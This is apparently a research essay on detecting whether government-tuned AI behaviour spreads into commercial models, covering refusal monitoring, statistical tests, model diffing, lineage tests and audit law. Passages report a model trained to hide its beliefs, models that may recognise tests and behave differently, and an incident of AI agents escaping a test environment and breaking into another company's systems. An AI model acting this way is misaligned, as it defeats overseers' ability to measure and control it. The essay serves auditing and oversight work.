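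Encyclopedia text rarely breaks a content policy, so refusals were uncommon. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are roughly 1.2% and 1.1%, so GPT-5 may have been only slightly more likely to repeat sensitive material. Length may not have been the real reason, though. GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, giving its length as one reason, yet it repeated longer pages on more than 380 occasions.

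AI Watchman also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the first week of September, while Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterward. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been reacting to the news, but they call this speculation.

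Both increases involved very few pages. The researchers collected at most ten per topic, so the increase on Israel came from four pages or fewer, and GPT-5's increase on abortion came from two. The system also sent each page only once per round, and GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages in some rounds but not in others.

To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the regular rounds. They conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. That seems right for GPT-4.1, but they had no repeated runs from before the increase, so its size is uncertain.

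AI Watchman tests OpenAI's moderation classifier separately from the models, which helps show where a change came from. When GPT-4.1 began refusing more pages about Israel, the classifier didn't flag more of them, and GPT-5 didn't refuse more. The change was therefore probably in GPT-4.1's weights or in the instructions it was given.

AI Watchman is a limited test of whether government-tuned behavior spreads into commercial models. It doesn't cover Claude, Gemini or Grok, and its regular rounds began in July 2025, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Gov. It also tests whether models will repeat an encyclopedia page, which is very different from helping an analyst plan something. The questions that Army veterans wrote for EdgeRunner AI would be a better starting point if someone tested the same companies' models with them every month.

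A monitoring system also needs to count evasions. GPT-5 sometimes replaces the requested text with a summary, or stops partway through and offers to continue. AI Watchman leaves these answers out of its refusal rate, so a model that switched from refusing to evading would look more permissive without being more helpful.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model's true refusal rate falls from 20% to 15%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of prompts needed on each date is:

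n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

Larger changes take far fewer prompts to detect. Detecting a fall from 40% to 28% takes about 240 prompts per date, while detecting a fall from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000.

The formula assumes 900 independent prompts. Sending 90 questions ten times each also produces 900 answers, but they contain less information because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. Repeats show how consistently the model responds to those 90 questions, but little about how it would respond to others.

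Using the same prompts on both dates can reduce the number of prompts needed. If 7% of them change from refused to answered and 2% change the other way, the refusal rate again falls by five points. About 280 prompts would then be enough, because only prompts whose outcome changed count in the test.

Tracking many subjects at once creates false alarms. AI Watchman groups its issues into 52 categories. If researchers ran a separate test on each one, with a 5% chance of a false positive, they should expect two or three apparent changes per round even if the model stayed the same. They would need to confirm a sudden change in one category with a larger test on new prompts before treating it as a finding.

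### Silent updates and tests of model identity

A commercial model's behavior can change from one year to the next under the same product name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The first round was in September 2025. A year later, only one of the four original models, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name through the same service. Given identical prompts, it still preferred founders from elite universities, but the preference was only about four fifths as large as before.

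Facchini couldn't establish what had changed in the model offered under that name. The 2025 software also hadn't recorded which version OpenAI's service reported using, so the comparison relies on the code that made the requests. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes to their models. Anyone who wants to compare next year's models with today's should therefore save the current models' answers now.

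Other researchers have developed tests that detect this kind of change without measuring refusals at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start with about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs for the model to continue. The tester collects ten answers to each prompt from two services, or from one service on two dates. The test then counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position. Leaving out a scaling step, the distance between the two sets is:

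distance = average matches within set 1 + average matches within set 2 − 2 × average matches between the sets

If two answers from the same set match in 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sets match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle.

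In simulations, the test typically detected changes such as compression about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers generated from Meta's published weights. Eleven of the services gave detectably different answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Their fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to migration. They trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. Even after one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Retraining a commercial model on material from government work would probably cause a similar change in its answers about gardening or history, but so would retraining it on anything else.

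Later methods are cheap enough to run all the time. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and check whether the average probabilities have shifted. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning. An hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

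The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 services, or about two per service per year. The drawback is that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, reported probabilities.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using prompts on which it is almost evenly split between two first tokens. With its randomness setting at the minimum, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt the same way every time. When two tokens are nearly tied, it alternates between them, and even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. They tried the method on 131 services and easily found suitable prompts for most of them.

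None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. In 2025, altered system prompts changed Grok's behavior on X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. The same year, technical faults degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. An identity test might have detected any of these changes, but none of them came from a decision about what the model should refuse.

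Identity tests are also unnecessary when a company announces a new model, because everyone knows the weights have changed. They work best as an alarm between releases. Researchers could run a cheap test every hour and pay for a large refusal test only when it detects something. Running AI Watchman weekly would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, so an alarm could save a lot of money. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests sharing the collected text through community-run observatories, which would also spread the cost.

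### Comparing military requests with other requests

A fall in refusals is stronger evidence that government work influenced a commercial model if the fall is largest on the requests that government customers care about. Suppose researchers test a commercial model before and after its developer signs a defense contract. Each time, they send 1,000 military requests and 1,000 requests on other sensitive subjects, such as drugs and medical risks. The results below are invented.

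| Requests | Refused before | Refused after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Other sensitive subjects | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

The other subjects give an estimate of how much the model loosened in general. Subtracting their fall from the military one leaves an extra fall of 7 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, combines the uncertainty of all four rates:

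√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points

The 95% range for the extra fall is therefore about 2 to 12 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for all of it.

The result still doesn't prove migration, partly because the military refusal rate started higher, so the same proportional cut would lower it by more points. Military refusals fell by 30% of their starting level and other refusals by 25%, which is nearly the same. If the developer had made a general change that removed a quarter of all refusals, the military rate would have gone from 40% to 30% and the other rate from 20% to 15%. That alone would make the military rate fall by 5 points more than the other, which is well within the range.

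Even a clear drop in refusals specific to military requests could have another cause, such as complaints from historians or makers of war games. The developer might also have decided years earlier that its model was too restrictive about weapons, and the looser model could then have helped it win the government contract.

Several rounds of testing before the contract would help show whether a change began after it. If the rate of refusing military requests had already been falling by a percentage point a month, a further fall would be little evidence that the contract had an effect. The contract would be a more likely cause if the rate had been flat for a year and then dropped in the first release after the contract.

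### Comparing developers

Researchers could also test models from developers that have no government variant. If those models' refusals of military requests fell just as much, the cause was probably something that affected the whole industry. Suppose their refusal rate fell from 38% to 31% on military requests and from 22% to 18% on other subjects, an extra fall of 3 points on military requests. If the extra fall at the developer with the government contract was 7 points, the contract could explain the remaining 4.

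This comparison needs far more data because it combines eight uncertain rates instead of four. With 1,000 prompts per rate, the standard error of the remaining 4 points is about 3.9, so the result could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a 4-point difference would take about 7,300 prompts per rate.

Each company changes its models for its own reasons, so a study of one contractor and three other companies has a sample of only four, however many prompts it sends them. Suitable comparison companies are also scarce. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all have Pentagon contracts. DeepSeek doesn't, but Chinese law affects what its models refuse.

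Competition could also hide real migration. If rivals copied a change that began with one developer's government work, refusals would fall in their models too, and the comparison would suggest that the contract had no effect.

### A pattern without a known cause

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows that a careful outside test can reveal a lot about how models behave without establishing the cause. The Board, which Meta funds through a trust, independently reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on requests about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely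 enforce them.

When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive places, where governments punish criticism, and 14% of those about permissive ones. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. One would expect this difference if the restrictive governments had put pressure on the companies.

Other results fit that explanation less well. When the Board asked for an opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive places. Refusal rates for requests involving violence were also similar, at 92% for the restrictive places and 94% for the permissive ones.

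Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps the model learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive, which could happen through ordinary training text without any government asking for it.

The Board said it couldn't determine whether the cause was biased training data, later training for acceptable behavior, deliberate restrictions, or some combination of these. The models' own explanations didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer criticizing Turkey's president and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then made all five flyers the Board requested about President Trump. Asking a commercial model whether it learned something from government work would be just as unreliable.

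The study also shows the problem with having few cases. The Board collected 13,524 responses, but they covered only ten places. It estimated that the odds of refusing to write critical material were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a 95% range from 2.8 to 27. The gap is very probably real, but its size is uncertain, and repeating the same questions about the same places would do little to narrow the range.

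### Distinctive traces

Refusal rates are weak evidence of where a model's behavior came from because many things can change them. An odd habit that makes sense only in a government setting would be much stronger evidence, even if it were harmless. OpenAI could trace its models' mentions of goblins to one personality's training because few other causes would produce them.

An example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that behavior tuned for a company's government customers has spread into its commercial models.

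| Observation | Chance of seeing it if migration occurred | Chance of seeing it otherwise | Researcher's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| A distinctive trace appears | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| No trace appears | 80% | 99% | 8% |

A drop in refusals barely changes the estimated probability of migration, because refusals were likely to fall anyway. Finding a trace of the government tuning raises the estimate a great deal, because such a trace would rarely appear without migration. But most migration in this example leaves no trace, so failing to find one lowers the estimate only slightly.

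Researchers could check whether commercial models are unexpectedly willing to work with documents marked as classified, because Claude Gov is meant to refuse less often when handling classified material. They could write a fictional report and make three copies, one unmarked, one labeled "Company Confidential" and one labeled "SECRET//NOFORN", a real U.S. marking for secrets that foreigners may not see. They would then ask successive versions of a commercial model to summarize each copy. If the model had become less restrictive in general, later versions should be more willing to summarize both labeled copies. Training for classified work would be a more plausible cause if willingness increased only for the copy with the government marking.

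Even that result could come from pretraining, since many leaked and declassified documents are on the public internet with their markings intact. A habit tied to a government customer's working conditions would be harder to explain that way. For example, a consumer chatbot might respond as if its user had a security clearance without being told so, or remind a student to move her essay to an approved network.

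Researchers could also use the developer's programming interface to test a commercial model with different system prompts. One might describe a classified network, another a hospital and a third a bank. Most models adapt to any professional setting, so a model that is somewhat more willing to comply on the classified network would be unremarkable. A sharp increase that occurs only with that prompt, and was absent in the previous release, would suggest that the model had learned from government training to behave differently in that setting.

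If researchers look for traces of government tuning by comparing 10,000 phrases across two versions of a model, hundreds will seem to have become more common by chance. They should pick the suspicious phrases from one half of the answers and check whether the same increase appears in the other half.

A genuine trace would show that some government-related material had reached the commercial model, but the model might have learned only a language or a report format from it. The evidence that behavior had also spread would be stronger if the odd phrases appeared mostly in answers to requests that the previous version had refused.

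### Obstacles to outside tests

The biggest obstacle is that the public can't use the government variants. Researchers don't know exactly which requests Claude Gov accepts. They also don't know how it phrases its answers, so they have to guess which traces to look for.

Outside researchers with access to the government variant could measure whether each new commercial model's answers are closer to the variant's than the previous model's were. Gao and colleagues measured such distances between 13 models and found that models from the same family were usually closest, so a small distance alone would be weak evidence of spread. A sudden decrease in distance on military subjects would be more informative. An agency could run the test itself on unclassified prompts and publish only the scores, if its contract and security rules allow that.

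If a classifier blocks a request, such as one about nerve agents, the tester can't tell whether the underlying model would have answered it. Claude Fable 5 could also pass a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester who missed the notice of the switch would attribute the answer to the wrong model. The Oversight Board turned off the extra filters that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services apply, so its test came closer to measuring the models themselves.

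Combining a refusal test with an identity test on harmless text can help show which layer of a system changed. A classifier for dangerous requests shouldn't affect how a model continues a paragraph about a bank. If refusals fall but the identity test finds no change, the company has probably adjusted a filter. If the identity test also finds a change, the company more likely changed the weights or the system prompt.

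Two testers may be using different models. Companies give some verified customers less restricted versions, so a researcher with approved access for security work could mistake that version for the ordinary product. A service can also send only some of its requests to a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines this practice in relay services, which pass users' requests on to other companies' models, and estimates the share of requests that went to a different model.

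The test itself can affect the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists benchmark evasion as one way a provider could hide that it had substituted one model for another. A model might also detect a test without its provider's help, because hundreds of blunt questions about explosives don't look like a normal customer's work. If it then refused more often than usual, the test would understate how permissive the model is.

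A constant error of this kind wouldn't matter much when comparing two dates. But a newer model may recognize tests better than an older one. The refusal rate in the test could then stay at 20% from one model to the next while the rate for real customers fell to 15%. Researchers could check for this by asking some questions both bluntly and inside a realistic task, such as editing a long report, and seeing whether the gap in refusal rates grows with each release.

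Published prompts are another weakness, because a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. AI Watchman's pages and code are public, and its instruction to repeat a page is easy to recognize. Keeping the prompts private helps, but the developer still receives every prompt that researchers send to its service. The safest approach is to write new prompts for each date, but detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would then take about 900 prompts per date, instead of the 280 needed when the same prompts are repeated.

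## Evidence from model internals, records and audits

Outside tests can show that a commercial model refuses less than it used to, but not which data or checkpoints the company used to train it. Someone with the weights of two models can look for signs that one came from the other, and someone with the training records may be able to look up the data and checkpoints directly.

Auditors' level of access can greatly affect what they find. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send prompts did not.

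### Comparing two models' internals

Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried it on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Researchers had fine-tuned each for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice.

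Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each fine-tuned model and the model it came from. They recorded the activations halfway through the network for the first five tokens of each text, then averaged the difference between the two models. They interpreted this difference with a technique that translates activations into words. They also added an enlarged version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing. When they did this to a model trained on facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista, it wrote about a cake-baking method.

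They gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no internal evidence. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone, and the agent identified this preference from the activations without sending any prompts. That is only one model, but it suggests that diffing could detect some traits that a keyword search of the training data would miss.

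The traces weakened considerably when the researchers mixed one unrelated text into the fine-tuning data for every ten examples, and with equal amounts the agents generally failed. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. Post-training for a commercial model is also broad, so a small set of government examples would probably leave a much fainter trace than the baking facts did.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) had more success with diluted data in *Diff Mining*. Their method needs only the scores that each model gives to every possible next token. At each position in a text, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts which tokens appear on the lists most often. It outperformed Minder and colleagues' method even when the fine-tuning text was mixed with twice as much unrelated text.

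They also tested a 70-billion-weight Llama model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models score highly, and then to hide those beliefs. One pass found words related to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" ranked highly because the model believed that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing it. A belief about color words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

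An auditor could use this method to compare two successive commercial models on intelligence reports as well as web pages. If the newer model gave higher scores to classification markings, that would suggest it had learned from government material. A greater willingness to answer might be harder to detect, because it isn't tied to particular words.

Model diffing can work on commercial models, at least for finding changes in style. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found differences that Google hadn't documented. For instance, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Kocher and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes a method that exaggerates the difference between two models to bring out rare behavior. Developers can therefore compare models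 themselves, but none has published a comparison of a government variant with a commercial model.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A lineage test compares two models' weights for signs of shared ancestry. The tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) rely on the fact that the units within a layer have no natural order. Shuffling the units and adjusting their connections to match would not change the model's outputs. Two models that started from different random weights should therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a model and its fine-tuned copy usually do have them.

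The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units come in the same order in both models. In a set of 21 models, it identified all 69 pairs of related models, including some in which one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares its origin with Meta's Llama 2 70B. A developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units after training, but the researchers devised a second version that still works after shuffling.

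A positive result adds nothing if a company already says it built its government variant and commercial model on the same base. The test would be more useful if the company claimed to have pretrained a new base for the commercial model.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of determining which of two models came first. The method needs a third model from the same family. It measures the change in weights from one model to each of the other two, then calculates the cosine of the angle between those changes. A cosine of 1 means both changes point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are unrelated.

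When the starting model is the parent of the other two, the cosine is usually close to 0 (0.023 on average), because each child's training moved the weights in a different direction. When the starting model is one of the children, the cosine is higher (0.553 on average), because the paths to its parent and its sibling both involve undoing its own training. On 176 checkpoints, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs. It was less reliable at distinguishing parent-child pairs from siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

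An auditor could apply the same geometry to an old commercial model, the government variant fine-tuned from it and the new commercial model. Suppose government training and new commercial training each move the weights the same distance, in unrelated directions. Measured from the old commercial model, the cosine between the changes to the other two would be:

| How the company made the new commercial model | Cosine |
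|---|---|
| Trained it from the old commercial model | 0 |
| Did the same, then merged in the government variant at a 10% share | 0.11 |
| Did the same, then averaged the result equally with the government variant | 0.71 |
| Trained it from the government variant | 0.71 |

These values are calculated, and values from real models would be less clear. A company would probably use some of the same new examples for both models, which would raise the cosine even if no behavior had migrated. Li and colleagues found that their method tends to fail when two models' training changes overlap in this way, or when one change is much smaller than the other. Most of their tests used models trained directly from a base model, and the method can't identify which models went into a merge.

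Weight tests also can't detect distillation. *modelDNA* (2026) describes distillation as invisible to them "by construction", because the student model inherits no weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student and its teacher as independent, and *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven lineage tests on very small models, labels distilled students as unrelated to their teachers. A government variant could therefore have generated half of a commercial model's training examples without a lineage test finding any connection.

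The main obstacle to lineage tests is access to model weights, which commercial developers keep secret for their leading models. Li and colleagues used models that anyone can download, as did Zhu and colleagues, whose largest model had 70 billion weights. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Li and colleagues needed about eight hours on one graphics processor to test all their language models.

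### Screening the training data

An auditor with a company's training data might have millions of examples to check, and could screen them with persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and other researchers described in 2025. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations that is associated with a character trait, such as flattery.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how researchers can automatically compute a persona vector from a plain description of a trait. They collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the model's activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that adding persona vectors to the activations of OLMo-3, an open model, shifted its traits 3 to 10 times as much as adding random or scrambled vectors.

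Researchers screen a dataset by running its examples through a model and measuring how strongly the model's activations point along the vector. A high score suggests that training on that example would push a model toward the trait. For data from a government project, the obvious trait to check would be willingness to answer requests that the commercial model refuses.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) shows how such a screen can fail. For each of seven false facts, the researchers prepared two kinds of training data, one of which tended to make a model misaligned. They compared the two kinds using vectors for eight undesirable traits in a model with 27 billion weights. Only the vector for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, separated the two kinds on every fact. Even that separation may have come from the researchers' instruction to the model writing the data to assert each claim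 without qualification.

The method also detects only the traits someone thought to check for. An auditor who screened for recklessness about weapons might miss data that made a model careless about fraud. Ma and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals with hardly any change along the main refusal direction, so a screen based on that direction alone might miss the training examples that weakened them.

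An auditor might instead have the government examples but not the commercial training data. The auditor could then use contamination tests, which check for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) found that post-training didn't weaken these signs in most of the open models it examined. It also tested leading commercial models through their public interfaces, but calls those results exploratory because they can't be checked against a public record of the training data. A government agency couldn't send classified examples to a public service, so it would have to test a commercial model with unclassified ones.

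### Records that would show the cause

Training records could settle much of what these methods can only suggest.

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Fork point | Which checkpoint each model started from | No exact fork point for any government variant |
| Datasets and reward models | Whether anything made for the government helped train the commercial model | Broad categories of training data |
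| Merge history | Which training runs went into the commercial model, and at what shares | Nothing about government runs |
| Refusals on one test set | How the two models differ, and on which subjects | Results for public models only |

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a public product and a restricted one that share the same weights, but not Claude Gov.

Even complete records of the data wouldn't prove that government examples made a commercial model more permissive. The developer could test this by returning to the checkpoint from before it added those examples, repeating the later training without them, and comparing refusals. It would need several repeats, because results can differ considerably between runs of the same training. This would cost far less than another round of pretraining but would still be expensive for a large model.

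If the relaxation spread through the company's rules and habits, the datasets might contain no government material. The evidence would be in earlier versions of behavior standards, reviewers' grading guides and classifier settings, along with the reasons staff gave for changing them. A dated message would be stronger evidence than anything in the weights if it proposed allowing a kind of request because an agency's model already handled it safely.

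### What disclosure laws reach

Laws on advanced AI mostly concern serious harm, which may not include a gradual fall in refusals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that even this did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law defines these narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

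SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but an engineer who found government examples in a commercial model's training data might have trouble showing a risk that serious. New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus on safety plans and incident reports, so it probably wouldn't reveal much more of the training history.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical records of their training and data, and to give them to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. If a company used government material to train a model it sells in Europe, that model's records should in principle show it, though a public summary by broad category might not.

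The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A commercial model that an army also uses remains covered, but a separate variant made only for an intelligence agency would not be. European regulators could therefore demand records of the commercial model but not necessarily of the government variant it needs to be compared with.

### Auditors and evaluators

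On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that both the team and the auditor or evaluator report to.

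The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, particularly against cyber, biological and chemical threats. That could include finding out whether a commercial model had become more willing to help with such threats, but not necessarily why. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the accord is one page long, so most of these details depend on what the companies arrange.

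Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, might see more. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger group of outside auditors with more independence but less access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. Neither pledge is known to cover government variants.

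According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under these terms, an investigation of whether government tuning had spread to commercial models would fail if the agreed questions didn't cover the point where the two versions split.

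Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access an auditor needs. In one experiment, a developer sometimes swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input, and the auditor had to detect the swaps. Access to the model's internals mattered most for this task, although the experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, not language models. An auditor comparing refusals should therefore run both models directly if possible, instead of relying on answers the company supplies.

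Goyal and colleagues found that access to a single internal layer provided most of the benefit for detecting lies in four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A company worried about its trade secrets might accept this more readily than handing over all its weights. But the amount of access an auditor needed depended on the task, and they didn't test anything like the spread of behavior from government to commercial models.

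### Lawsuits and Congress

Public-records requests can obtain documents held by the government, but companies hold most of the training records. The Intercept's lawsuit therefore produced contracts, not lists of datasets. Even a contract's contents can be hard to establish, as The Intercept's dispute with the Pentagon over "minimal refusal rates" shows. Biddle reports that Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the department's research chief, promised a full account of how the document came to be released. Tiedeman suggested that "stray voltage or wires crossing" might explain the confusion, and later stopped responding to The Intercept's questions.

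Anthropic's lawsuit against the government revealed more about the technology, because the company had a reason to explain how its model worked and the court needed those facts to reach a decision. But neither side was trying to find out whether Claude Gov had influenced commercial Claude, so the case produced little evidence on that question.

Congress can ask the Pentagon directly. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. In a July 6 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had provided almost no details of the contracts.

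She asked ten questions and requested answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. The questions covered the full contract terms, any changes proposed during negotiations, safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and how the department compares different companies' models. Complete answers might reveal the terms for OpenAI's "Mission Models" that the government redacted in The Intercept's copy of the February agreement.

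None of Warren's questions was about training data or shared weights. Congress could ask which checkpoint each government variant came from and whether the developer may use anything made for that variant in its commercial models. The Pentagon might not know the answers, so Congress would probably have to ask the companies as well. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas to compel a response, which a single senator can't do with a letter.

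### Checking the classified half

An auditor may need a security clearance to examine a government variant, and the government decides who gets one. Without clearance, an auditor could still inspect the commercial model's records and any unclassified data that the developer created for the government. That might be enough to find a reused dataset, but not to rule out other connections.

One possible solution is for a cleared auditor to examine both models and publish only whether anything passed from the government variant to the commercial one. No company or government appears to have proposed this. It could work as follows:

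1. The developer brings the commercial model's weights and training records into the secure facility that holds the government variant, so that nothing classified has to leave.
2. The auditor compares the records of checkpoints, datasets, reward models and merges, and runs lineage tests on the weights.
3. The auditor gives both models the same refusal test.
4. After a security review, the auditor publishes yes-or-no answers to questions agreed in advance.

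An auditor who asked only whether the two models share data or checkpoints would almost always get a yes, because models built on the same base share all their pretraining. It would be more useful to ask whether the commercial model started from, or merged in, a checkpoint trained for a government customer, and whether its training used anything that the company made for that customer or that the government variant wrote, scored or selected.

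The auditor would also have to trace where each dataset came from and interview the people who made it, because a search for identical files would miss datasets that had been reformatted or had their answers rewritten.

A yes would show that material had crossed over, but only further training experiments could show that the material made the commercial model more permissive. Staff could still have changed their standards because of government work even if the answer were no. The agreement would also have to guarantee that every answer is published, because government reviewers could otherwise classify an embarrassing yes.
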